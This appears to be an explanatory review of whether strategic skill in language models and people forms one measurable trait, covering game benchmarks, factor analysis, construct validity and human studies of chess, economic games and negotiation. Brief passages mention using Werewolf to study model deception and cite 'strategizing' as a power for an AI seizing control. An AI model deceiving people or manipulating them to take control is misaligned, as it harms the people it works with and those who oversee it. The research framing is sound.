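# Is strategic capability one measurable trait? Evidence from games, negotiation, forecasting and planning

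## What it would mean for strategic capability to be one trait

Strategic capability is skill at choosing actions when the result depends on what others do or on many of one's own later choices. In artificial intelligence, researchers mostly apply the term to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They score these models on playing chess and poker, haggling over prices, bluffing in party games, forecasting world events and running simulated shops. People often talk as though all these scores reflected a single quantity, like height.

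Two 2026 papers reach conclusions that sound opposed. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models play one another at fifty newly generated card games, which it calls generalized betting games (GBGs), and concluded that "general strategic intelligence is a phenomenon in the space of GBGs". *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reported on a public platform where models compete at chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. It found that strength in one game did not carry over consistently to the others, and called strategic gameplay "inherently multifaceted".

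The card games all have two players, private hands and chips at stake, and the claim of a general phenomenon covers only that family. Game Arena's designers, by contrast, chose three games because they differ. Both conclusions could be true, and deciding between them depends on which tasks count as strategic and what calling strategic capability "one trait" implies.

### Strategic tasks and how they differ

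A task is strategic if the best action depends on what other agents will do, or on a long chain of one's own later actions. Adding two numbers is not strategic, because the answer depends on neither. Dependence on other agents is the classic criterion. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) described adversaries who watch and interpret each other, each "acting with a view to the expectations that he creates". For language models, *LLM Strategic Reasoning* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes agents who anticipate and respond to others' actions under uncertainty. Including dependence on one's own later actions extends the term to planning. A shopkeeper who orders stock in March to sell in June may face no particular opponent, but the value of the order depends on what she does in between.

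Tasks that meet this definition can have very little else in common. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a study of language-model agents in ten games, sorts games by who can see what, whether chance plays a part, how the players' payoffs relate, whether players can talk, and how far ahead they must plan. In game theory, a game has perfect information if every player sees the whole state of play, as in chess, and imperfect information if some of it is hidden, as in poker. In a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss, while in a general-sum game, such as bargaining, both sides can gain.

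| Task | Information | Payoffs | Communication | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Perfect | Zero-sum | None | Dozens of moves |
| Two-player poker | Imperfect: private cards, and luck in the deal | Zero-sum | None beyond the bets | A few decisions per hand |
| Bargaining | Usually imperfect: each side knows its own limit | General-sum | Offers, often with talk | A few rounds |
| Werewolf | Imperfect and unequal: the werewolves know who they are | Opposed between teams, shared within a team | Open discussion | Several nights and days |
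| Forecasting | Imperfect: the event has not happened yet | No opponent; points for accuracy | None | One answer, about events weeks or months off |
| Simulated business | Imperfect: demand is uncertain | Mostly general-sum | Messages to suppliers and customers | Hundreds of decisions or more |

In Game Arena's version of Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly on the werewolf team. They remove a victim each night, and each day everyone argues and votes on whom to expel. Forecasting is a borderline case under the definition. A forecast about an election or a treaty depends on what other people will do, but those people don't react to the forecast, so the forecaster doesn't have to outwit them.

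One way to identify the skills a game requires is to infer them from its rules. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* derives six kinds of demand this way, including search and planning, reasoning about uncertainty and reasoning about other minds. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues assign planning and search to chess, belief updating and risk to poker, and deception and social inference to Werewolf. These assignments are plausible, but they rest on argument. Finding out whether the models that play poker well also lie well requires scores, and some idea of what the scores measure.

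### Traits and indexes

Psychologists use the word "construct" for a property that they cannot observe directly and infer from several measurements. If they assume that the property also causes those measurements, they call it a latent trait. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that language-model benchmarks are in the same position as psychological tests, because users care whether a system can do mathematics, and its results on one set of maths questions are only evidence of that.

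Physical fitness is a familiar case. In *Body mass index and physical fitness in university students*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 16,292 Chinese students to give each a single fitness score from six tests: lung capacity, a 50-metre sprint, a standing long jump, a sit-and-reach stretch, a middle-distance run, and either sit-ups or pull-ups. They converted each result into standard deviations above or below the average for the student's sex, then added up the six numbers.

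That score could reflect a general fitness that helps people both sprint and stretch well, which each of the six tests measures imperfectly. Or it could be only a sum that summarises the results without reflecting any underlying trait. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), a short paper by Dutch psychologists, compares this kind of sum, called an index, with the Dow Jones average, which summarises share prices but does not cause economic growth. The paper adds that if a trait causes the scores, replacing one good test with another changes the precision of the measurement but not what is measured. With an index, changing the tests changes what is measured. We can always average ratings for chess, poker and Werewolf to make an index, but the average would reveal a trait only if some other set of strategic tasks gave much the same result.

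Wei and colleagues declined to treat their score as a trait. No two of the six tests correlated above 0.39, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. By contrast, *Evaluation of Latent Models Assessing Physical Fitness and the Healthy Eating Index* (Maitland, Brauer and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 293 Canadian adults, one common dimension fitted four tests well and accounted for 53% of the variation in them. But the researchers had dropped a fifth test, flexibility, because it did not fit with the rest. They also estimated oxygen uptake, the measure most closely tied to the common dimension, with a formula that includes treadmill speed, the measure with the next closest tie. The result was therefore partly due to the choice of tests and the overlap between two of them. Anyone who tests models on games can make the same mistakes, by leaving out a game that does not fit with the others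 or by running every game through the same software.

It is harder to say whether a language model has anything inside it that the word "trait" refers to. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, weighs three accounts of what makes a test valid. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that the attribute must exist and that differences in it must cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the way people use a score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl (1955) held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning beyond behaving in the relevant ways, and that researchers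 can easily fill in the network by giving the same model more tests. This account seems right for studying whether scores are related, but it is less helpful for changing a model, which requires knowing what causes what.

### Rank correlation

Chess results come as ratings and poker results as chips won, so the raw numbers do not compare directly. The usual remedy is to compare orderings. Rank the same models from best to worst on each task, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

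ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The formula applies only when there are no ties. A value of 1 means identical orderings, 0 means no relation and −1 means one ordering is the reverse of the other.

Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E at chess and B, A, C, E, D at bargaining. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Although that is a high correlation, two random orderings of five models reach 0.8 or more one time in fifteen. If only the best and worst models had changed places, ρ would have been −0.6. With ten models, chance alone still produces a ρ of about 0.56 or more one time in twenty. Studies of games seldom include many more models than that, so a single correlation from one of them is highly uncertain. The measure also ignores the size of the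 gaps between models, so a narrow lead counts the same as a large one.

The scores themselves may be wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is the corrected version of a study of seven models. When the researchers rechecked the raw responses, they found that their software had recorded default values as the models' choices, that one game had the wrong target for correct play, and that their data could not determine the correlation between two strategic skills. Random scoring errors pull correlations towards zero, while a fault that affects the same models in every game makes unrelated skills look linked.

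### Five claims

"Strategic capability is one trait" runs together at least five claims:

1. Rankings of models correlate positively across strategic tasks.
2. One factor, meaning a single statistical dimension computed from the scores, explains most of that correlation.
3. The factor is more than general capability, a model's overall level on ordinary benchmarks, strategic or not.
4. The score predicts performance on strategic tasks outside the test.
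5. Improving one strategic skill improves the others.

They get more demanding roughly in that order, and each can hold while the next fails.

Rankings can all correlate positively without a single factor behind them. Suppose three board games and three talking games have correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between the groups. All fifteen correlations are positive, but describing them takes two dimensions, one for the board games and one for the talking games. The students' fitness tests show a less pronounced version of this pattern, with the leading dimension accounting for 33% of the variation and the second for a further 17%.

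A single factor can also reflect general capability instead of strategic capability. Kearns analysed benchmark results from a public leaderboard and found one dominant factor that appeared to stand in for model size, with bigger models doing better at nearly everything. If the same holds for strategic tasks, chess and bargaining scores will produce a strong factor that has nothing to do with strategy. In the fitness data, lung capacity and long jump correlate at about 0.62 in one of Wei and colleagues' analyses, but no pair of tests correlates above 0.39 once each student is compared only with others of the same sex. The likely reason is that men on average have much larger lungs and jump about half a metre further, which inflates the correlation in a mixed group. The corresponding check for models is a partial correlation, which measures how closely two measures are related with a third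 held constant. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on the validity of language-model benchmarks, states that a good test correlates with tests of similar things, and only with those.

A factor that survives that check may still predict nothing outside the test. Suppose some developers trained their models on large archives of chess games and others did not. Scores on full games, set openings and chess puzzles would share a strong factor, and it would hold up after correction for general capability, because the archives did nothing for the models' coding or mathematics. But the factor would not predict which model bargains well. Chess engines are the extreme case. Specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model at chess, according to *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the Google post that launched Game Arena, but they cannot negotiate.

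Finally, even if scores on one skill predict scores on another, training the first may not improve the second. Poker scores might predict bargaining scores very well because each new generation of models has more computing power and better training data, which improve both skills. Training one model further on poker could then raise its poker score without changing its bargaining score, which would make the prediction wrong for that model. Claim 5 is the only one of the five about the effect of an intervention, and comparing finished models cannot establish it.

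Game Arena's result counts against claim 1, at least for chess, poker and Werewolf. *GENSTRAT* gives evidence on claims 1 to 4, mostly within one family of games.

### Who needs the answer

Developers use games to see what their models can do and, increasingly, how they behave. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026), Google DeepMind product manager Oran Kelly presents Werewolf as a safe place to study how well models deceive and detect deception before anyone deploys them. This use depends on claim 4 being true, because what a model does in the game matters only if it is evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. A developer choosing what to train on needs claim 5 to be true.

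Whether strategic capability is one trait affects how much evaluations cost. Game Arena used 900,000 hands of poker to rank ten models. If a score on one cheap game predicted performance in the other settings, evaluators could run only that game. Otherwise, they must test models in each setting that matters.

Whether strategic capability is one trait matters most to people who judge the risks of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists "strategizing" among the most important powers for an AI trying to take control of the world, and describes it as achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. This description combines both parts of the definition of a strategic task into one ability. If strategizing is one ability, a language model that plays chess badly is probably also bad at manoeuvring against people, but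 that inference fails if it is several abilities.

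## How a common factor is found, and what finding one does not show

We need evidence that skill at chess and skill at manoeuvring against people go together across many models before we can infer that a model bad at one would be bad at the other. Psychologists faced the same problem with mental tests. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on quite different tests correlate positively, and proposed that one general intelligence, now usually called g, explained the pattern. His work led to factor analysis, a technique for finding a small number of dimensions that can reproduce the correlations among many tests. Researchers now apply it to language models, with models in place of people.

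### From scores to factors

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per task. Take an invented example in which a very large number of models play two board games, chess and Go, and two social games, Werewolf and a haggling game. The analyst converts each column into standard deviations above or below its average, so that chess ratings and haggling profits share a scale, and then computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Suppose these are the results:

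| | Chess | Go | Werewolf | Haggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Go | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Werewolf | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Haggling | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the four columns that varies most from model to model. Its weights form an eigenvector of the table, which means that multiplying them by the table scales them all by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. If the squared weights add up to 1, the eigenvalue equals the variance of the weighted sum. With equal weights on all four games, every row gives 1 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3, so the eigenvalue is 2.3. With weights of the same size, but positive for the board games and negative for the social games, it is 1 + 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.3, or 1.1. Chess minus Go gives 1 − 0.7, or 0.3, and so does Werewolf minus haggling.

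The four eigenvalues add up to 4, one unit for each task, so the largest accounts for 2.3/4, or 57.5%, of the variance in the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual share for human mental tests. The weighted sums are called principal components, and a task's loading is its correlation with a component. All four games have a loading of 0.5 × √2.3, or 0.76, on the largest component, which looks like evidence of a general strategic trait.

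But the data came from two skills, calculation and reading people, which are unrelated across models. Each board game depends on calculation with a weight of 0.82 and on reading people with a weight of 0.18, and each social game has these weights reversed. The remaining 30% or so of each game's variance is specific to that game. The correlation between two games is the sum of the products of their weights, which is 0.82² + 0.18², or 0.7, for chess and Go, and 2 × 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.3, for chess and Werewolf. These are the correlations in the table. The component on which every game loads at 0.76 is therefore the sum of two unrelated skills, and collecting data on more models would not change that.

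Factor analysis in the strict sense removes the variance specific to each task and analyses only the variance the tasks share, whereas principal components analysis mixes the two. In the example, the shared variance has eigenvalues of 2.0 and 0.8, so the general factor accounts for 71% of it. The same data yield 57.5% or 71% depending on the method, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

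The arithmetic also does not determine which description is correct. A general factor plus a board-versus-social contrast reproduces the table perfectly, and so does a calculation factor plus a people-reading factor. Analysts call switching between these descriptions rotation, and they choose between them based on interpretation.

The correlations can at least rule out a single factor. If only one factor linked the games, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings. The chess–Go correlation times the Werewolf–haggling correlation would then equal the chess–Werewolf correlation times the Go–haggling correlation, but here the products are 0.49 and 0.09. Testing a structure that the researcher specified beforehand is called confirmatory factor analysis, whereas exploratory factor analysis derives the structure from the data. *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay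 by a statistician, argues that failing such a test is decisive evidence against the specified structure, but that passing often means little because very different arrangements of causes can produce nearly the same correlations.

### How many factors to keep

An analysis of four tasks always yields four components, and most of them are noise. An old rule of thumb, the Kaiser criterion, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single task does. But unrelated scores also produce eigenvalues above 1 by chance, especially when there are few models.

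In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed a remedy called parallel analysis. The analyst makes thousands of random tables of the same size as the real one, for instance by shuffling each column separately, which removes any relation between the tasks. A factor is kept only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables. In one of Krakauer's analyses, with nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, high enough to keep the factor under the Kaiser criterion. The 95th percentile from the shuffled tables was 1.92, so the second factor was dropped under parallel analysis.

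Parallel analysis can also miss a factor. For 22 models and four benchmarks, Krakauer's cutoffs were 1.81 for the largest eigenvalue and 1.30 for the next. If only 22 models had played the invented games, the first eigenvalue, 2.3, would pass and the second, 1.1, would fail, so the analyst would report one factor in data that came from two skills. Krakauer, who had between 7 and 22 models in each analysis, never retained more than one factor. Kearns, with 4,395 models and 19 tasks, retained five. The tasks also differed, but sample size probably explains part of the difference. A dozen models provide too little data for parallel analysis to show more than one factor, so there may be more than the one it keeps.

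### Holding general capability constant

Suppose that a single factor does emerge from a set of strategic tasks. It could still be nothing more than general capability. The partial correlation tests for this by asking whether models that beat their own general level at one task also beat it at another. For tasks x and y and general capability z, the formula is:

r(xy, holding z constant) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

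In another invented example, chess and bargaining correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.75 with general capability. The numerator is 0.6 − 0.5625, or 0.0375, and the denominator is 0.4375, so the partial correlation is about 0.09. Almost all of the correlation between the two strategic skills therefore comes from the tendency of better models to do better at everything.

The correction is only as accurate as the measure of general capability. Suppose a fifth of the variance in that measure is random error. Its correlation with each task drops from 0.75 to 0.67, and the partial correlation rises to 0.27. A researcher could easily mistake this for a modest strategic trait, though the increase comes entirely from measurement error. Correction can also hide a real strategic trait. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) corrects benchmark scores for each model's release date, and points out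 that the part of a score that rises with date contains real progress. If developers have been getting better at teaching strategy in particular, correcting for date removes some of the strategic capability we want to measure.

Removing a general factor from the same tests used to compute it can produce negative correlations among the leftover scores even when the skills don't trade off. Krakauer removed the first component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten leftover correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off between skills that the general factor had hidden. But his five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so each model's five leftover scores must add up to nearly zero. When five quantities always sum to zero and vary about equally, their correlations average about −0.25 whatever the data. The mean is therefore no evidence of a trade-off.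 Differences between pairs are more informative, and his two hardest reasoning benchmarks still correlated at +0.59.

### Where a general factor can come from

Even if the factor is real and survives these corrections, it could have arisen in several ways. Spearman proposed a common cause. On this account, models differ in a single capacity that every strategic task draws on. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, compare this to a set of mediocre thermometers whose readings agree because they all measure the same temperature. Their main objection to g is that a century of research has not produced agreement on what the common cause is.

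The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in the 1910s that tests can correlate without a common cause. He proposed that each test draws on many small abilities, and that tests correlate because they share some of them. *g, a Statistical Myth* reports a simulation of this with 11 imaginary tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Each test score was the sum of between 232 and 882 abilities, and only three abilities entered into all 11 tests. One factor accounted for 47.8% of the variance in the scores of 1,000 simulated people, and the data passed the standard test for having a single factor. That share was unusually high, but the average over a thousand repeats was 29%, still a remarkable share to come from overlap alone. Process overlap theory, a modern version, also does without a general ability. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that, in this theory, test items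 call on several mental processes and no process is common to all of them.

Overlap seems especially likely for language models playing games. To play almost any game through text, a model must read the rules, keep track of the state over many turns and reply in the required format. A model that does these things badly will lose at both chess and haggling, though nobody would call these skills strategic. According to van der Maas and colleagues, critics of Thomson's account reply that some very narrow tests load highly on g and that some closely similar tests correlate only modestly. With language models, researchers can test for overlap directly by changing the harness, the software that shows a model the game and collects its moves. If a correlation vanishes when the harness tracks the state for the model, the correlation came from state-tracking.

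Skills may also help each other grow, which psychologists call mutualism. Van der Maas and colleagues borrow an equation from ecology, where species that benefit one another flourish together:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of skill i, aᵢ is its rate of growth, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from skill j. Even if the limits are unrelated across skills, so that there is no common source of talent, people's final levels correlate positively. Some evidence from people supports the model. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary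 and Reasoning in Young Children*, replicated the result with 227 children aged 6 to 8.

The last possibility is that the pool mixes groups with different average scores, and for language models it is the one to suspect first. For example, a pool might contain ten old models and ten new ones. Within each generation, chess and bargaining scores are unrelated, but the new models score two standard deviations higher on both. The correlation across all twenty would be 0.5, entirely because of the gap between generations. Mixing small models with large ones has the same effect. Pooling people of different ages raises a similar problem, but people, unlike language models, are not redesigned every few months to score higher on the tests. When Krakauer removed the trend with release date from five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

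Correcting for date or size can expose a mixed pool, but it can't distinguish between the other explanations, because they can imply the same correlations. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model in which all skills help each other equally has exactly the same covariance matrix as a one-factor model with equal loadings. All of these processes may also operate at once. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as training a model on one game and testing it on another, or tracking how its skills change during training. This is easier to do with language models than with people, whom psychologists can't retrain at will.

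### What distorts the correlations

The correlations are fragile, most obviously because the samples are small. With twelve models, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. Factors are even more fragile, because the analysis picks whichever combination of scores varies most, even if it does so by chance. In Krakauer's shuffled tables of nine models and six benchmarks, where the scores were unrelated, the largest eigenvalue still reached 2.91 or more, nearly half of the variance, one time in twenty. More rows do not necessarily help. Zhu's study includes 421 model configurations, but many are the same base model with different settings for how long it reasons, and these add less information than separate models would.

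Noise usually works the other way. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that would repeat if the models took the test again, and random error lowers a correlation according to this rule:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If chess ratings have a reliability of 0.9 and Werewolf results, which depend on luck and on the other players, have a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.8 between the two skills would appear as 0.48. A weak correlation between two games is therefore poor evidence that the skills differ, unless we know how reliable each game's results are. Researchers can estimate this by splitting each game's matches into two halves and correlating the halves. Noise is also why Game Arena needed so many hands of poker to rank its models.

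The range of models matters at least as much. If a correlation is 0.7 in a broad pool, it will typically fall to about 0.44 when a study keeps only models whose chess ratings spread half as widely. A study of ten leading models will therefore tend to find weaker correlations between games than one that also includes older and smaller models, although both are right about their own pools. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate test questions by the abilities that each demands, point out that if nearly all models in a generation have some capability, or nearly all lack it, it explains none of the differences among them and cannot appear as a factor. For example, a factor analysis of today's best models would give no weight to understanding the rules of chess, although every chess player needs to understand them.

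Ceiling effects are an example of the same problem. Once most models score near 100% on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the test correlates less with everything else. Games against a fixed opponent have a ceiling if the opponent is weak and a floor if it is very strong. Matching models against each other mostly avoids both. Differences in difficulty can also create a factor. Easy tasks distinguish only among weak models and hard tasks only among strong ones, so tasks of similar difficulty correlate with each other and may appear to measure a separate skill.

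Finally, one test may measure different things in different models. A model trained on millions of chess games may recall good moves that another model has to calculate, so the same rating can reflect different abilities. A test that measures the same thing in every group has what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with human exams, says that invariance cannot be assumed across models trained to different degrees on different data. The usual check is to look for questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal ability, which requires first matching the groups on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) notes that, for tests in several languages, this matching is ill-defined when the difference between the groups also affects their overall performance. Differences in training on game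 archives would raise the same problem.

### Whether benchmarks measure the right construct

A test has construct validity if it measures the property that people use it to measure. The classic way to check this, which Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959, is to measure each of several traits by each of several methods. Two measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits (discriminant validity). If different traits correlate strongly whenever they are measured by the same method, the method is producing part of the correlation.

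Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this procedure to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. On capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as benchmarks for the same concept. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed poorly. Some benchmarks with the same scoring method or task structure agreed better than benchmarks for the same concept. One popular test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

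These results suggest that a study of games should test each skill in at least two formats. If every strategic task is a game played through the same text interface, a general factor might reflect only skill with that interface. A researcher could test calculation with full chess games and written chess puzzles, and opponent modelling with poker hands and written questions about an opponent's likely cards. If scores on chess games correlate more strongly with scores on poker hands than with scores on chess puzzles, the scores depend heavily on format.

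The labels also need checking. The ADeLe Team defined 18 abilities in advance, rated how much of each the questions in 14 benchmarks require, and compared the abilities required with those the benchmarks' designers had set out to measure. In nine of the 14, the two lists had no ability in common. That figure depends on the team's own rating scheme, which the team is urging others to adopt, but it is a reason not to assume that a poker score measures opponent modelling just because poker seems to need it.

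An analysis that retains only one factor may still not justify using a single score. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations with results on 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Parallel analysis kept one factor, and the four professional benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Zhu then hid each of those four benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven, using either the single factor or three factors. Three factors gave better predictions under the best-fitting methods, lowering the squared error by 0.037 on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. The gain was small and reversed under methods based on decision trees, but it also held for the other eight benchmarks and for any number of factors from two to five. For predicting how a model will bargain from how it plays other games, testing predictions of hidden scores is more useful than counting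 factors, because it directly measures how much a single number leaves out.

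## Whether strategic skill is one trait in people

People's strategic skills correlate much less strongly with one another than scores on the mental tests that led Spearman to propose g. Some people are better than others at chess, bargaining or forecasting year after year, but researchers have found only weak correlations between different strategic skills, and sometimes none.

### Chess and intelligence

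Chess has official ratings, so psychologists have studied it more than almost any other skill. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four broad abilities (reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed), which means that ability accounts for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. Numerical ability had the strongest correlation with chess skill, at 0.35. Visual and spatial ability had the weakest, at 0.13, which is surprising for a board game.

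The correlation with reasoning was 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. This drop fits the psychologist Anders Ericsson's argument that long practice lets experts get round the limits of their general ability. But it could also arise because ranked players differ less in skill. Their ratings had an average standard deviation of 148 points, against 200 for the rating system as a whole. The standard correction for a narrow range raises 0.14 only to about 0.19, so range explains at most part of the drop. Age could explain more of it, because the unranked players were mostly children.

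These figures bear on claim 3, that a strategic factor is more than general capability. Suppose bargaining skill, like chess skill, correlates at 0.24 with intelligence, and the two skills have nothing else in common. They would then correlate at 0.24 × 0.24, or about 0.06, so good chess players would be only slightly better bargainers than average. If strategic skills correlate much more strongly than this in people, something besides intelligence must connect them.

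Testing claim 5, that improving one strategic skill improves the others, requires training experiments. In a separate 2016 meta-analysis, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, two of Burgoyne's co-authors, reviewed 24 studies of chess lessons. Pupils who took the lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more on mathematics, reading and cognitive tests than other pupils. Few of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so the gains could have come from novelty or extra attention. Sala and Gobet later found that better-designed experiments tended to show smaller effects. The studies did not test bargaining or poker, so they provide little direct evidence about claim 5. However, mathematics draws on the ability most closely related to chess, and the evidence for transfer even to mathematics is weak.

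### Depth of reasoning in economic games

Economists can measure strategic reasoning in many games with the "level-k" model, in which a level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player makes the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player makes the best reply to level 1, and so on. If a person's level were a trait, it would carry over from game to game.

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested this with 116 students and two families of games. In one of their four "undercutting" games, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player who picks 4 wins $10 from one who picks 5, 6 or 7, and a player who picks 1, 2 or 3 wins $10 from one who picks the next number up. A level 1 player picks 4, the best choice against random play. Each higher level responds to the level below, so level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and anyone who reasons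 further picks 1.

In the six guessing games, each player has a range and a multiplier, and earns more the closer their guess is to their own multiplier times the other player's guess. Suppose Ann must guess between 100 and 500 with a multiplier of 0.7, and Bob between 300 and 900 with a multiplier of 1.3. At level 1, Ann assumes Bob guesses at random, which averages 600, so she guesses 420. At level 2, she expects Bob to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of her range, so she guesses 273.

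The researchers then counted how often the same person showed the same level twice:

| Comparison | Same level both times | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games against all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

Students' levels were fairly stable within the undercutting games and barely stable within the guessing games, and their levels in one family were unrelated to their levels in the other. The ranking of students did not carry over either. When one student had a higher level than another in the undercutting games, the order reversed in the guessing games in 25.0% of comparisons and held in 22.7%. Claim 1, that rankings correlate positively across strategic tasks, does not hold for these games.

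Two features of the experiment make that conclusion less certain. First, only 14% of choices in the guessing games exactly matched any level's prediction, compared with 49% in an earlier experiment with the same kind of game, whose players first had to pass a test on working out best replies. The levels in the second family were therefore mostly rough estimates, which tends to weaken any correlation with them. Second, a higher level does not always mean more skill. Most students played at level 1, so level-2 players earned the most, and players who reasoned further and expected others to do the same earned less. A person who changes level between games may have correctly guessed that opponents will behave differently.

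Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent Depth of Reasoning in Level-k Models*, looked for consistency across games without first estimating anyone's level. They gave 224 students 20 games in five classes and varied each player's payoffs separately. In three of the classes, a level-1 player should react only to changes in their own payoffs and a level-2 player only to changes in the opponent's. In each of these classes, about a fifth of the students followed one of these patterns, but only one of the 224 did so in all three.

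A statistical model that Cooper and colleagues fitted to the choices assigned 89% of the students to types that switch levels from game to game or from one class of games to another. But students who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning used higher levels more often, so people seem to lean towards deeper or shallower reasoning without having a fixed depth. A model fitted to four classes of games also predicted the spread of the group's choices in the fifth, which shows that a population can have a stable profile even when its members do not.

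Other researchers have linked that tendency to ordinary mental abilities. *Cognitive Skills, Strategic Sophistication, and Life Outcomes* (Fé, Gill and Prowse, 2022) found that children's level of play depends on both cognitive ability and theory of mind, the capacity to work out what others think and want. Only theory of mind predicted whether a child responded to an opponent's intentions. *How cognitive skills affect strategic behavior* (Gill, Knepper and colleagues, 2025) found that cognitive ability and practical judgment both predict deeper reasoning in a number-guessing game. However, people with better judgment chose the game-theoretic solution, zero, less often.

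The benefit of cognitive ability can even reverse as games get harder. In a study of 230 players, *Learning in Interactive Decision-Making* compared people who tend to check their first intuitions with people who don't. The checkers made the game-theoretically correct choice more often in games that take two steps of reasoning (66% vs. 50%), but less often in games that take three (20% vs. 25%).

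### Negotiators and forecasters

We need to know whether bargaining skill is stable within bargaining before asking whether it carries over to other tasks. In *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?*, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues (2008) had people bargain with several partners in turn and attributed 46% of the variation in economic results to stable differences between individuals. *In Search of Master Negotiators* (2023) lists this study among strong evidence for such differences, but adds that scholars have no agreed method for scoring a negotiator's performance.

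A later study, *On the relative importance of individual level characteristics* (2018), used twins as stand-ins for each other, so that the same pairing could in effect bargain twice without remembering the first time. Who was matched with whom explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. If Ann does better than Dan against Bob but worse than Dan against Carol, a single score for each of them cannot predict both results. *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (2023) found that negotiators behave very consistently from one partner to the next, but the same behaviour can succeed with one partner and fail with another.

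In their meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein found that cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and several personality traits all have some value in predicting how well someone negotiates, though researchers had long believed that personal traits hardly matter. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, Elfenbein found in one study that highly intelligent negotiators created more value for the two sides to share but claimed slightly less of it for themselves. The two effects largely cancelled out, and intelligence made no significant difference to performance. Negotiation alone may therefore involve two skills, creating value and claiming it, that relate differently to intelligence.

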